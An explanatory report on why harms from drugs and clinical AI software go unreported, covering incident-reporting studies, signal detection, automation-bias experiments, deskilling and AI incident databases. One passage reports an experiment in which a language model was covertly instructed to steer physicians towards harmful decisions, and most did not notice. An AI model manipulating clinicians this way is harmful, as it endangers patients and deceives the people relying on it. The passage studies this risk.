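Vaccine reporting can catch a much larger share of some severe reactions. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) cites earlier work in which the US system captured 47% of cases of intussusception, a bowel blockage, after rotavirus vaccine and 68% of cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine.

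Even a distinctive reaction can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, is usually caused by a drug. The review of hospital practice cites a Canadian study of 674 cases over six years, of which only 4% reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Doctors in both countries could hardly have missed these reactions, so much of the difference is probably due to whether anyone routinely sent in the form.

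### The reasons clinicians give

In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 studies of why clinicians don't report. They sorted the reasons using a list based on the 1976 list that the drug-safety researcher W. H. W. Inman called the "seven deadly sins".

"Ignorance" came up in 56 of the studies and "lethargy" in 55. Ignorance covers clinicians who don't recognise a reaction, don't know how to report one, or think that only serious or unexpected reactions count. Lethargy includes lack of time and forgetting. The share of clinicians who gave these reasons was much lower than the share of studies that reported them, averaging 38% for ignorance and 33% for lethargy.

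Other reasons for not reporting involve doubt about the cause. In 22 studies, clinicians thought it nearly impossible to be certain that a drug had caused a particular reaction. In 29, they lacked confidence or feared looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion. A radiologist who misses a nodule while using AI would have at least as much reason to doubt that the AI caused the error, because the radiologist also read the scan.

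These surveys can't explain all of the underreporting, because doctors can only give reasons for not reporting reactions they suspected. To learn about reactions they never recognised, someone has to find the harm first and then check whether anybody reported it.

### Which harms hospital staff left out

The US health department's inspector general took that approach in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012), starting with a random sample of 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008. All were on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Reviewers screened the patients' records for signs of possible harm, and doctors then read the flagged cases and identified 302 harms from medical care. The office described each harm to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had recorded it.

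Hospitals answered for 293 of the harms, and their staff had reported 40 of them, or 14%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the office asked two years after the events and some hospitals may not have found every report. These were only internal hospital reports, and a case would have needed a further step to reach a regulator.

The severity of a harm made no measurable difference to whether staff reported it. They reported 12.9% of the more serious harms and 14.2% of the temporary ones. Staff reported two of the 18 harms that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and the 16 they did not report included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

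The type of harm mattered far more. Staff reported all five falls that injured a patient, but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much fluid through a drip and none of the five cases of clots in the deep veins or lungs. If staff had reported a random 14% of harms, the chance of all five falls being reported would have been about 1 in 20,000. With several dozen categories of harm, at least one unusual result was likely, but not one this improbable.

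A fall happens at a particular moment, and hospitals train staff to report it, but excess fluid builds up over hours and can look like heart failure. Some administrators the office interviewed worried that underreporting could draw resources towards harms that are easy to see, such as falls, and away from slower ones, such as blood clots.

The office also asked administrators why staff had not reported each harm. For 62% of all harms, the administrators thought staff had not considered the event reportable. Several of their explanations would also apply to the lung nodule that the software missed.

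| Why staff probably didn't see the harm as reportable | Share of all harms | Would this fit the missed nodule? |
|---|---|---|
| No perceptible error caused it | 12% | Yes, the scan seemed to have been read normally |
| It was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% | Yes, if staff know that the software misses some nodules |
| It caused little harm, or staff put it right | 11% | Only if someone found the nodule in time |
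| It happens often in hospitals | 8% | Yes, radiologists also miss nodules without software |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% | Yes, possibly two years later |

These were the administrators' guesses about what their staff had been thinking, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Another 25% of the harms were of kinds that staff usually reported but hadn't in these cases. If staff had reported all of those, the hospitals' systems would have captured 38% of the harms instead of 14%, but would still have missed most of them.

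HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* repeated the exercise for patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of 266 harms, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. Hospitals had missed 86% ten years earlier, but the new study also counted harms as captured if hospitals had found them through other kinds of surveillance, which may account for much of the apparent improvement. Hospitals most often found the captured harms by reviewing medical records (54%) or through real-time monitoring of patients (40%).

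Hospitals were still no more likely to capture severe harms than temporary ones. They said that 20% of the harms they missed were hard to tell apart from the patient's underlying disease, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the captured harms to an outside body, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

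### Finding a signal in incomplete reports

Drug regulators still discover new side effects from reports, even though they never hear about most reactions. Analysts compare reports across drugs, looking for a reaction that makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. They don't need to know how many people took each drug to do this.

| | Reports of tendon rupture | Reports of anything else | All reports |
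|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Tendon rupture accounts for 3% of the reports on drug X and 0.3% of the reports on other drugs. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. A similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, multiplies the numbers on each diagonal and divides one product by the other:

(12 × 99,700) ÷ (388 × 300) ≈ 10.3

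A high ratio, called a signal, gives investigators a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the drug causes the reaction. Alshammari used both ratios and two related measures to look for a link between statins and a type of kidney inflammation in FDA reports from 2017 to 2024.

The method can still work when many reactions go unreported. If clinicians reported half as many cases of every reaction to every drug, each number in the table would halve and both ratios would stay the same. *A VigiBase Descriptive Study of Fluoroquinolone-Associated Peripheral Nervous System Disorders* relies on this when it assumes that underreporting is about as common for the comparison drugs as for fluoroquinolones.

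Some kinds of uneven reporting also leave the odds ratio unchanged. If clinicians became three times as likely to report any problem with drug X, both numbers in the first row would triple and the ratio would still be 10.3. The ratio would also stay the same if they became more likely to report tendon ruptures from any drug, because both numbers in the tendon rupture column would rise by the same factor.

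The ratio becomes misleading when reporting changes for one combination of drug and reaction. If a newspaper linked drug X to tendon ruptures and doctors then reported twice as many of them, the 12 reports would become 24 and the other counts would stay the same. The ratio would roughly double, even though the drug was no more dangerous. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study, lists media attention among the influences on reporting, along with how serious the reaction is, how new the drug is and who sends the report. According to the study, nobody can work out how much each one contributes.

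Analysts also need enough reports that pair the drug with the reaction, with at least three being a common rule of thumb. Reporters must name both clearly, which MAUDE's fields and codes make difficult when the product is AI.

Choosing a comparison group would also be hard. Two products, reported mostly for wrong results, account for 594 of the 943 AI reports that Babic and colleagues found. Another product with a worrying share of wrong results could look normal beside them. Analysts could exclude the two products, but only 349 reports would remain for all the others.

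### Rare clots and ordinary heart attacks

On 13 April 2021, US health authorities recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They had received six reports of people with both clots in the veins that drain blood from the brain and a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. More than 6.8 million people had received the vaccine.

Six reports were enough because it is so unusual for clots to occur with a shortage of platelets, which doctors normally expect to cause bleeding. The patients also fell ill within two weeks of their injection, and doctors were already on the alert because European regulators had just linked similar clots to AstraZeneca's vaccine.

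The authorities knew how many doses people had received, which made it easier to judge the risk. US researchers could also turn 66 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, into rates. According to NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Reports of Anaphylaxis After Receipt of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccines in the US*, there were 4.7 reported cases per million doses of Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. These are minimum rates, since people may not have reported every case. AI devices usually lack the usage figures needed to calculate even a minimum rate.

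Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, caused heart attacks. Doctors easily recognise most heart attacks, but many older people with arthritis have one without taking rofecoxib. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack while taking the drug therefore had little reason to suspect it.

The first strong evidence came from the VIGOR trial, which Merck had designed to test whether rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial, published in 2000, included about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Heart attacks occurred in 0.4% of the people on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen might be protecting the heart, and the trial could not rule that out because it had no placebo group.

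A later trial, APPROVe, compared rofecoxib with a placebo in about 2,600 people to test whether the drug could prevent bowel polyps. Heart attacks, strokes and other clot-related events affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 people per year. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after it went on sale.

At those rates, about half of the events in people taking rofecoxib would have happened anyway, and no doctor could have told which ones. The missed cancers in the earlier screening example present the same problem.

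David Graham of the FDA and colleagues added evidence from ordinary care by studying the medical records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a large US health insurer and hospital group, who had taken painkillers of this general type. They found 8,143 cases of serious coronary heart disease and compared those patients' prescriptions with those of similar members who had not fallen ill. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a closely related drug. Graham's team estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases in the United States.

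In the reporting chain, rofecoxib's harm got past the noticing step and failed at tracing. A cancer that software misses can fail at both.

### A drug reaction and an algorithm's error compared

The table follows a distinctive drug reaction and a subtle algorithm error through the reporting chain. The numbers are invented, except for the 6% in the reporting row, which comes from the median that Hazell and Shakir found.

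| Step | Distinctive drug reaction | Subtle algorithm error |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share that someone notices | 90% | 5% |
| Share of those that someone traces to the product | 80% | 10% |
| Share of those that someone reports | 6% | 6% |
| Expected reports | About 4 | 0.3 |

The algorithm causes ten times as many harmful events as the drug but leads to less than a tenth as many reports. The drug produces an average of 4.3 reports, which gives a regulator about an 80% chance of receiving the three required by the rule of thumb. For the algorithm, the average is 0.3 and the chance is below 1%. Tripling the share of events reported would raise the algorithm's average only to 0.9.

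The 6% is probably too low for the last step alone, because the studies behind it compared reports with all the reactions researchers could find, including some that clinicians never noticed or never connected to a drug. A higher figure would raise both columns by the same factor, so the drug reaction would still be 144 times as likely to lead to a report. That difference comes entirely from noticing and tracing.

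The 5% and 10% are the least certain numbers in the table, though experiments on clinicians using AI give some idea of how often people notice its errors. Not every algorithm error belongs in the right-hand column. Wrong labels on an ultrasound image, for example, are easy to notice and trace, whereas the figure for tracing would have been very low for rofecoxib's heart attacks. Both drugs and algorithms can cause harm that looks unusual or ordinary, and reporting works much better for the unusual kind.

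### Where the comparison with drugs holds

The comparison with drugs is most convincing for the last step of the chain, reporting a problem once a clinician has recognised it. Clinicians who are too busy to report a drug reaction, or unsure of its cause, will probably have the same reasons not to report a software error. It would be surprising if they reported a much larger share of the AI errors they recognise than of the drug reactions.

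The comparison with drugs is weaker for the earlier steps, such as noticing that something went wrong. A drug reaction gives a doctor something to notice, such as a change in the patient's skin or blood test. A false all-clear from software produces no such sign, so overall underreporting for this kind of error could easily be higher than 94%.

Record studies may also be harder for software. Kaiser Permanente could list everyone who had received rofecoxib because it had their prescriptions. For a similar study of the lung software, researchers would need to know which scans the software had read, which version read them and whether the radiologist saw the result. If hospitals don't keep that information with the patient's record, researchers can't tell which patients' care involved AI.

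Suspected software errors are easier to retest than suspected drug reactions, because a company can rerun a saved scan, while a doctor can seldom safely give a patient the drug again to see whether the reaction returns.

The inspector general's method could provide the missing figures for AI. Researchers would collect a sample of errors without relying on reports, then check whether each one appeared in the hospital's incident system, the manufacturer's complaint files or MAUDE. If 18 of 300 errors had been reported, the estimated reporting rate would be 6%, with a plausible range of roughly 4% to 9%.

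If screening software misses five cancers in every 10,000 people, finding 300 misses would take about 600,000 scans, more than twice the number of women for whom radiologists used AI in the German breast-screening study. It would take less work to start with patients newly diagnosed with cancer and look back for earlier scans that the software passed as clear. Specialists would then have to judge whether the cancer was visible on those scans, ideally without knowing the software's result.

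The researchers would also need a second sample, made up of errors that a user could see immediately, such as wrong labels on an ultrasound image. For both samples, they would ask the staff involved whether anyone had noticed the error and whether anyone had blamed the software. If clinicians had reported similar shares of both kinds of error, AI reports would be incomplete but reasonably representative. If they had reported many of the wrong labels and almost none of the missed cancers, a regulator would learn very little about missed cancers from the reports, however many it received.

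## Whether clinicians notice when the algorithm is wrong

Before anyone can report an algorithm's error, someone has to doubt the output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, makes that less likely. It may lead a clinician to act on wrong advice, for example by ordering a biopsy of a harmless spot that the software marked. A clinician may also fail to act because the software didn't flag a problem, as when a radiologist passes an abnormal scan that the software left unmarked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people made both kinds of error with older automation, in settings such as aviation.

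After either error, the clinician and the software agree, so the clinician has nothing to report.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that recorded both doctors' errors and whether they noticed anything odd. The 225 physicians, from 42 countries, all worked in neurocritical care. Each made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions about anonymised cases from that field, with help from a language model. Without telling the physicians, the researchers instructed the model to guide them towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful ones in the other.

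The physicians made harmful choices at 2% of the targeted decision points with the helpful version and 49% with the harmful one. Correct choices fell from 83% to 25%, and more experienced physicians did not clearly do better. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 (74%) reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

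This was a harsh test, because a model instructed to mislead is probably more persuasive than one that makes an unintended error. But the 26% who reported something unusual had also made a harmful decision, so a vague suspicion did not always protect the patient.

A smaller trial used ordinary-looking mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave half the doctors unaltered recommendations and gave the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

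Doctors given error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop in those cases may have been about twice as large. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered critically evaluating its output. The course evidently wasn't enough to prevent the drop, but the trial had no untrained group, so it's unclear whether the course helped.

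### When the software marks nothing

In July 2026 a University of Nottingham group published an eye-tracking study of mammography. Adnan Taib led the research, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Ten readers examined mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool produced the errors itself, but the researchers selected the 60 cases so that it was wrong on 28.

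According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the tool had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the tool. They also looked at the images slightly less intently, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. This change is small compared with the fall in sensitivity, so the readers may often have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

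False alarms had the opposite effect. On normal mammograms that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly gave the all-clear 39% of the time with AI, up from 21% without it. The tool's scores may explain this. On one normal mammogram, it marked three areas but scored none above 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there without AI, but only two did with it. The readers had also seen the images before, which may have helped.

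A false alarm gives the radiologist a particular spot to examine and reject, but a missed cancer gives no such prompt. Similarly, the Boston doctors complained about unwanted reminders but overlooked missing ones.

Hiding doubtful outputs only partly solves the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 US clinicians made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure. Wrong predictions made them less accurate. Withholding those predictions improved accuracy but made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients. Undertreatment increased only among clinicians new to AI, who may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance.

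### Earlier experiments and the effect of experience

In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

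Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with 457 US clinicians, using written cases of acute respiratory failure. Unlike Dratsch's team, they included a condition without AI. Showing clinicians an image-based explanation of the AI's prediction did not reliably protect them from being misled when the AI was biased.

| Experiment and measure | Correct advice | No advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
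| Barrit and colleagues, correct decisions | 83% | – | 25% |
| ChatGPT-4o trial, correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | – | 76.1%, with errors in half the cases |
| Nottingham study, sensitivity for cancers the tool missed | – | 71% | 39% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | – | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | – | 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy | 75.9% | 73.0% | 61.7% |

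Experience helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study, but even the most experienced got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. It helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, where nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI.

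Some of this may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label.

### Ordinary errors by an accurate product

These experiments contain far more errors than a good product would make. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied an AI whose errors occurred naturally. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI improved their accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. With its help, 477 readings changed from wrong to right and 32 changed from right to wrong.

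The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of these (22%) and made the same error as the AI in 93 (78%). In 81 of those 93, however, the same pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so only 12 diagnoses changed from right to wrong with it.

Some studies would count all 93 as automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, even though a resident might have made the same mistake alone. That overstates the harm AI causes. But the cause of the agreement hardly matters for reporting, because a pathologist who would have misread the slide the same way alone can't be expected to notice the AI's error.

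The 12 readings are still a substantial share of those in which the pathologist could have caught the error. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses could have been correct without AI, so the pathologists gave up at least 31% of their correct answers. This estimate is rough because the 120 readings probably cover only about 15 cases, each read by the same eight people.

Two other experiments report lower figures because the denominator is all readings, including those where the AI was right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of the cells in a sample. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 of 560 readings (7%) and corrected a wrong one after correct advice in 29. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but made the errors larger. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*,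 a study of deposits in the neck arteries, 33 of 800 readings by junior doctors (4.1%) were correct without AI and wrong with it.

### Whether doctors learn from what happens to patients

A doctor who misses an algorithm's error in one patient might still notice a pattern after seeing enough patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this under easy conditions. They showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a treatment and half less sensitive. The labels had no predictive value, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and learned the result immediately.

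The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. Their own treatment decisions had influenced the evidence they saw. At those treatment rates, a physician would see about 19 treated patients recover in the first group and 12 in the second, which seems to confirm the labels unless the physician compares recovery rates. In a second experiment the treatment had no effect, and the physicians failed to realise that too.

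In real clinics, results arrive months later, if at all, and often go to a different doctor, so clinicians are unlikely to notice a poorly calibrated tool from experience alone.

### One missed nodule from scan to diagnosis

In the invented case below, the lung software makes one subtle error. A patient with a cough has a chest scan that shows a faint nodule next to a blood vessel.

| Stage | What happens | What people can no longer find out |
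|---|---|---|
| Output | The software scores the nodule at 0.48. It marks only spots that score 0.50 or more, so it leaves the scan unmarked. | How close the software came to marking it, unless it saves low scores |
| Clinician | The radiologist hesitates over the spot, sees no mark and decides it is part of the vessel. | The radiologist's first impression |
| Record | The radiologist writes "no suspicious nodule" and doesn't mention the software. | That AI played any part |
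| Treatment | The family doctor reads the report and treats the cough as an infection. | Nothing new, but the doctor now has no reason to question the scan |
| Discovery | Twenty months later, another hospital finds a tumour. The first hospital has updated the software twice. | Which version read the scan, unless the hospital kept a log |
| Review | A specialist looks at the old scan, sees the spot and records a human oversight. | Any reason to tell the manufacturer |

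Information lost at the second stage is the hardest to recover. A hospital can automatically save scores and version numbers, but only the radiologist knew that they had hesitated over the scan. By the time the case is reviewed, the radiologist may not remember the scan, and may never have known whether the missing mark decided how they read it.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a possible remedy in which radiologists first read the scan without AI and write down their impression. In this case, the note might say "possible nodule, right lung". A reviewer who compared the note with the unmarked scan and the final report could see that the radiologist had changed their reading after using the software.

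Having clinicians form their own judgment before they see the AI's suggestion may also prevent some errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that researchers at the university found clinicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion first. But reading twice takes time, and hospitals buy the software partly to save time.

### Whether relying on AI weakens unaided skill

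A first reading without AI is useful only if the clinician can still do it well. In 2025, researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a bowel growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews this result.

The fall is a reason for concern, but it doesn't prove that doctors lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the mix of patients or the workload. Doctors may also have chosen to use AI for only some patients.

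A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds after compared with before (95% confidence interval) |
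|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, just outside both intervals. A fall that large therefore looks unlikely in the Norwegian group, but a smaller one is possible. The two studies counted different growths, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

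Some evidence suggests that AI can help trainees learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six doctors and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. With so few doctors, differences in talent could easily explain the result.

Loss of skill could therefore plausibly make clinicians less likely to notice the algorithm's errors in future, but this has not been established. All three studies also concern polyps, which doctors look for on live video. A radiologist who reads still images with AI for ten years might be affected differently.

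### Clinicians who overrule the software

Doctors sometimes ignore AI when it is right. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial, found that a language model working alone scored higher than doctors who could consult it, so the doctors must have left some good advice unused.

Specialists can also be very good at catching an AI's errors. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested an AI tool on X-rays of children with brittle bones. Most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76 of them. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture, so clinicians aren't always misled when software flags nothing. The count leaves out any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

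In other settings the disagreeing clinician is more often wrong. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, lists 1,537 readings in which a radiologist and the AI disagreed. The AI was right in 63% of them. Consultants were right in 45% of their disagreements and junior residents in 33%. If radiologists in a group like this reported every disagreement as an AI error, most of their reports would be wrong.

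Clinicians may also have a legal reason to go along with the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reported that researchers found doctors who disagree with it could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If doctors come to believe that, more of them may suppress their doubts, and keeping a written record of their first impressions would become riskier.

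A second reader offers another chance to catch an error. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large calcium deposits, but only 46% of those about small ones and 21% of those about benign masses.

Second readers catch human misses too. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 scans checked for bleeding in the brain. AI flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist had missed, and the second radiologist found 16 of them. But researchers re-examined only the 385 scans that at least one radiologist or algorithm had not read as negative, so any bleed that both radiologists and all three algorithms missed remained among the 3,517 scans counted as negative.

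### How far the experiments resemble practice

Staged experiments could exaggerate the problem. Participants know that no patient will suffer, and they often lack the earlier scans, medical history and colleagues that would help them spot a mistake. Researchers also tend to choose difficult or misleading cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

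These experiments could also understate how often clinicians miss the algorithm's errors. The advice was wrong in 30% of the main cases in Dratsch's experiment and 47% of those in the Nottingham study, which probably made readers suspicious. Guo's pathologists saw an error in about one reading in 44. At that rate, trusting the AI is usually the right decision, and a busy clinician has little reason to check it closely. Participants also know they are being watched, which may make them more careful.

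The natural errors are probably the better guide. Besides Guo's 22%, *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that readers rejected 30% of the AI's misses. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the AI's false alarms, reporting that readers followed 76% and that they rejected 30%, but by either figure they accepted most of them.

### What share of wrong outputs anyone could notice

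A rough estimate has to cover both the day of the error and the years afterwards. If *a* is the share of wrong outputs that the clinician overrules, *g* is the share of the rest that later evidence shows to be wrong, and *l* is the share of those for which somebody goes back to check the output, then:

share noticed = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *g* × *l*

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrules the output (*a*) | 10% | 25% | 40% |
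| Later evidence shows it was wrong (*g*) | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Somebody goes back to check the output (*l*) | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| All wrong outputs noticed | 11% | 29% | 61% |
| Noticed among those the clinician accepted | 1.5% | 5% | 35% |

Only the values for *a* have experimental support, and those for *g* and *l* are guesses. The middle value of *a* is close to the results for natural errors, and the high value is close to the 39% of missed cancers that the Nottingham readers still found.

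On the middle assumptions, people notice about 30% of wrong outputs, but clinicians overrule nearly all of those before they can do harm. People notice only 5% of the errors that get past the clinician. If somebody checked the output every time later evidence appeared, people would still notice only about 63% of all wrong outputs. The other 37% would leave no evidence that anyone could report.

The estimate counts every overruled output as a noticed error, which biases it upward. A radiologist may prefer another diagnosis without deciding that the software failed.

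To get a better figure, researchers would have to plant errors in ordinary work and see who reports them. They could take old scans with a known diagnosis, attach wrong outputs, and add them to a hospital's daily list under invented names, so that no current patient is at risk. Staff would have agreed in advance to occasional test cases without knowing when to expect them. For each case, the researchers would record the clinician's decision, any doubt about the software, and any report within 30 days. They would have to intercept these reports before they reached the manufacturer or the FDA.

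The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, or staff will become unusually alert. If researchers planted errors in 2% of scans, they would need 15,000 scans to include 300 errors. If clinicians noticed a quarter of those errors, the researchers could estimate that share to within about five percentage points. Measuring how often clinicians report the errors they notice would take far more scans. If they reported 6% of them, 300 planted errors would produce four or five reports. Producing 50 reports would take about 3,300 planted errors in 167,000 scans.

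After the 30 days, the researchers could show clinicians the errors they had accepted and ask them to file a report if they thought one was needed. If many filed reports, failure to notice errors would be the main obstacle to reporting. If few did, better detection alone would not bring in many more reports.

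## Whether AI incident databases catch what regulators miss

Even when someone notices an AI error, the device rules may not cover the product. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information, twice as many as in 2024. About 72% of those users had turned to ChatGPT and only 15% to a product from a healthcare provider, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). AI incident databases are public collections of AI failures, compiled mostly from news stories and submissions. They accept cases involving any kind of software, so they could hold cases that the FDA never receives.

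### Software outside the device rules

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, from the legal definition of a device. The FDA revised its reading of that exemption in January in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must not analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must also work from ordinary medical information, support the clinician's decision instead of driving it, and let the clinician see the basis for each recommendation. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the maker of an exempt product doesn't have to meet the FDA's requirements before or after sale. Those requirements include the duty to report malfunctions.

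The lung software in the earlier examples is still a device because it analyses scans, but a program that suggests a drug based on a patient's written record may not be one. The FDA also plans to ease enforcement for some tools that give a clinician a single recommendation, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The exemption relies on clinicians to review the software's reasoning and reject bad advice, but many clinicians failed to do so in the experiments on automation bias.

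Software that advises patients directly is generally still a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers. General chatbots are harder to classify because the legal definition depends on what a product is meant for, and companies mostly sell chatbots as general assistants, whatever people ask them.

AI scribes, which listen to appointments and write the notes, often fall outside medical device rules too. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the NHS was using 27 of these products and that none had medical device status. Scribes also have little oversight in Australia, according to the Australian Department of Health's *FOI 26-3154* (2026), and some suppliers tell doctors that a scribe can raise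 their revenue by 30% with no extra hours or consultations.

### How the databases find their entries

Researchers who study AI incidents mostly use three databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), which contributors and editors build; the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD runs; and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC).

| Database | How entries get in | What counts | Size |
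|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | People submit reports and editors review them | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | 1,460 incidents in 2026 |
| AIM | Software groups news articles and a language model classifies them | Actual harm (an incident) or plausible harm (a hazard) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in 2026 |
| AIAAIC | People submit reports and editors review them | A public event that causes or could cause harm | 905 entries in May 2024 |

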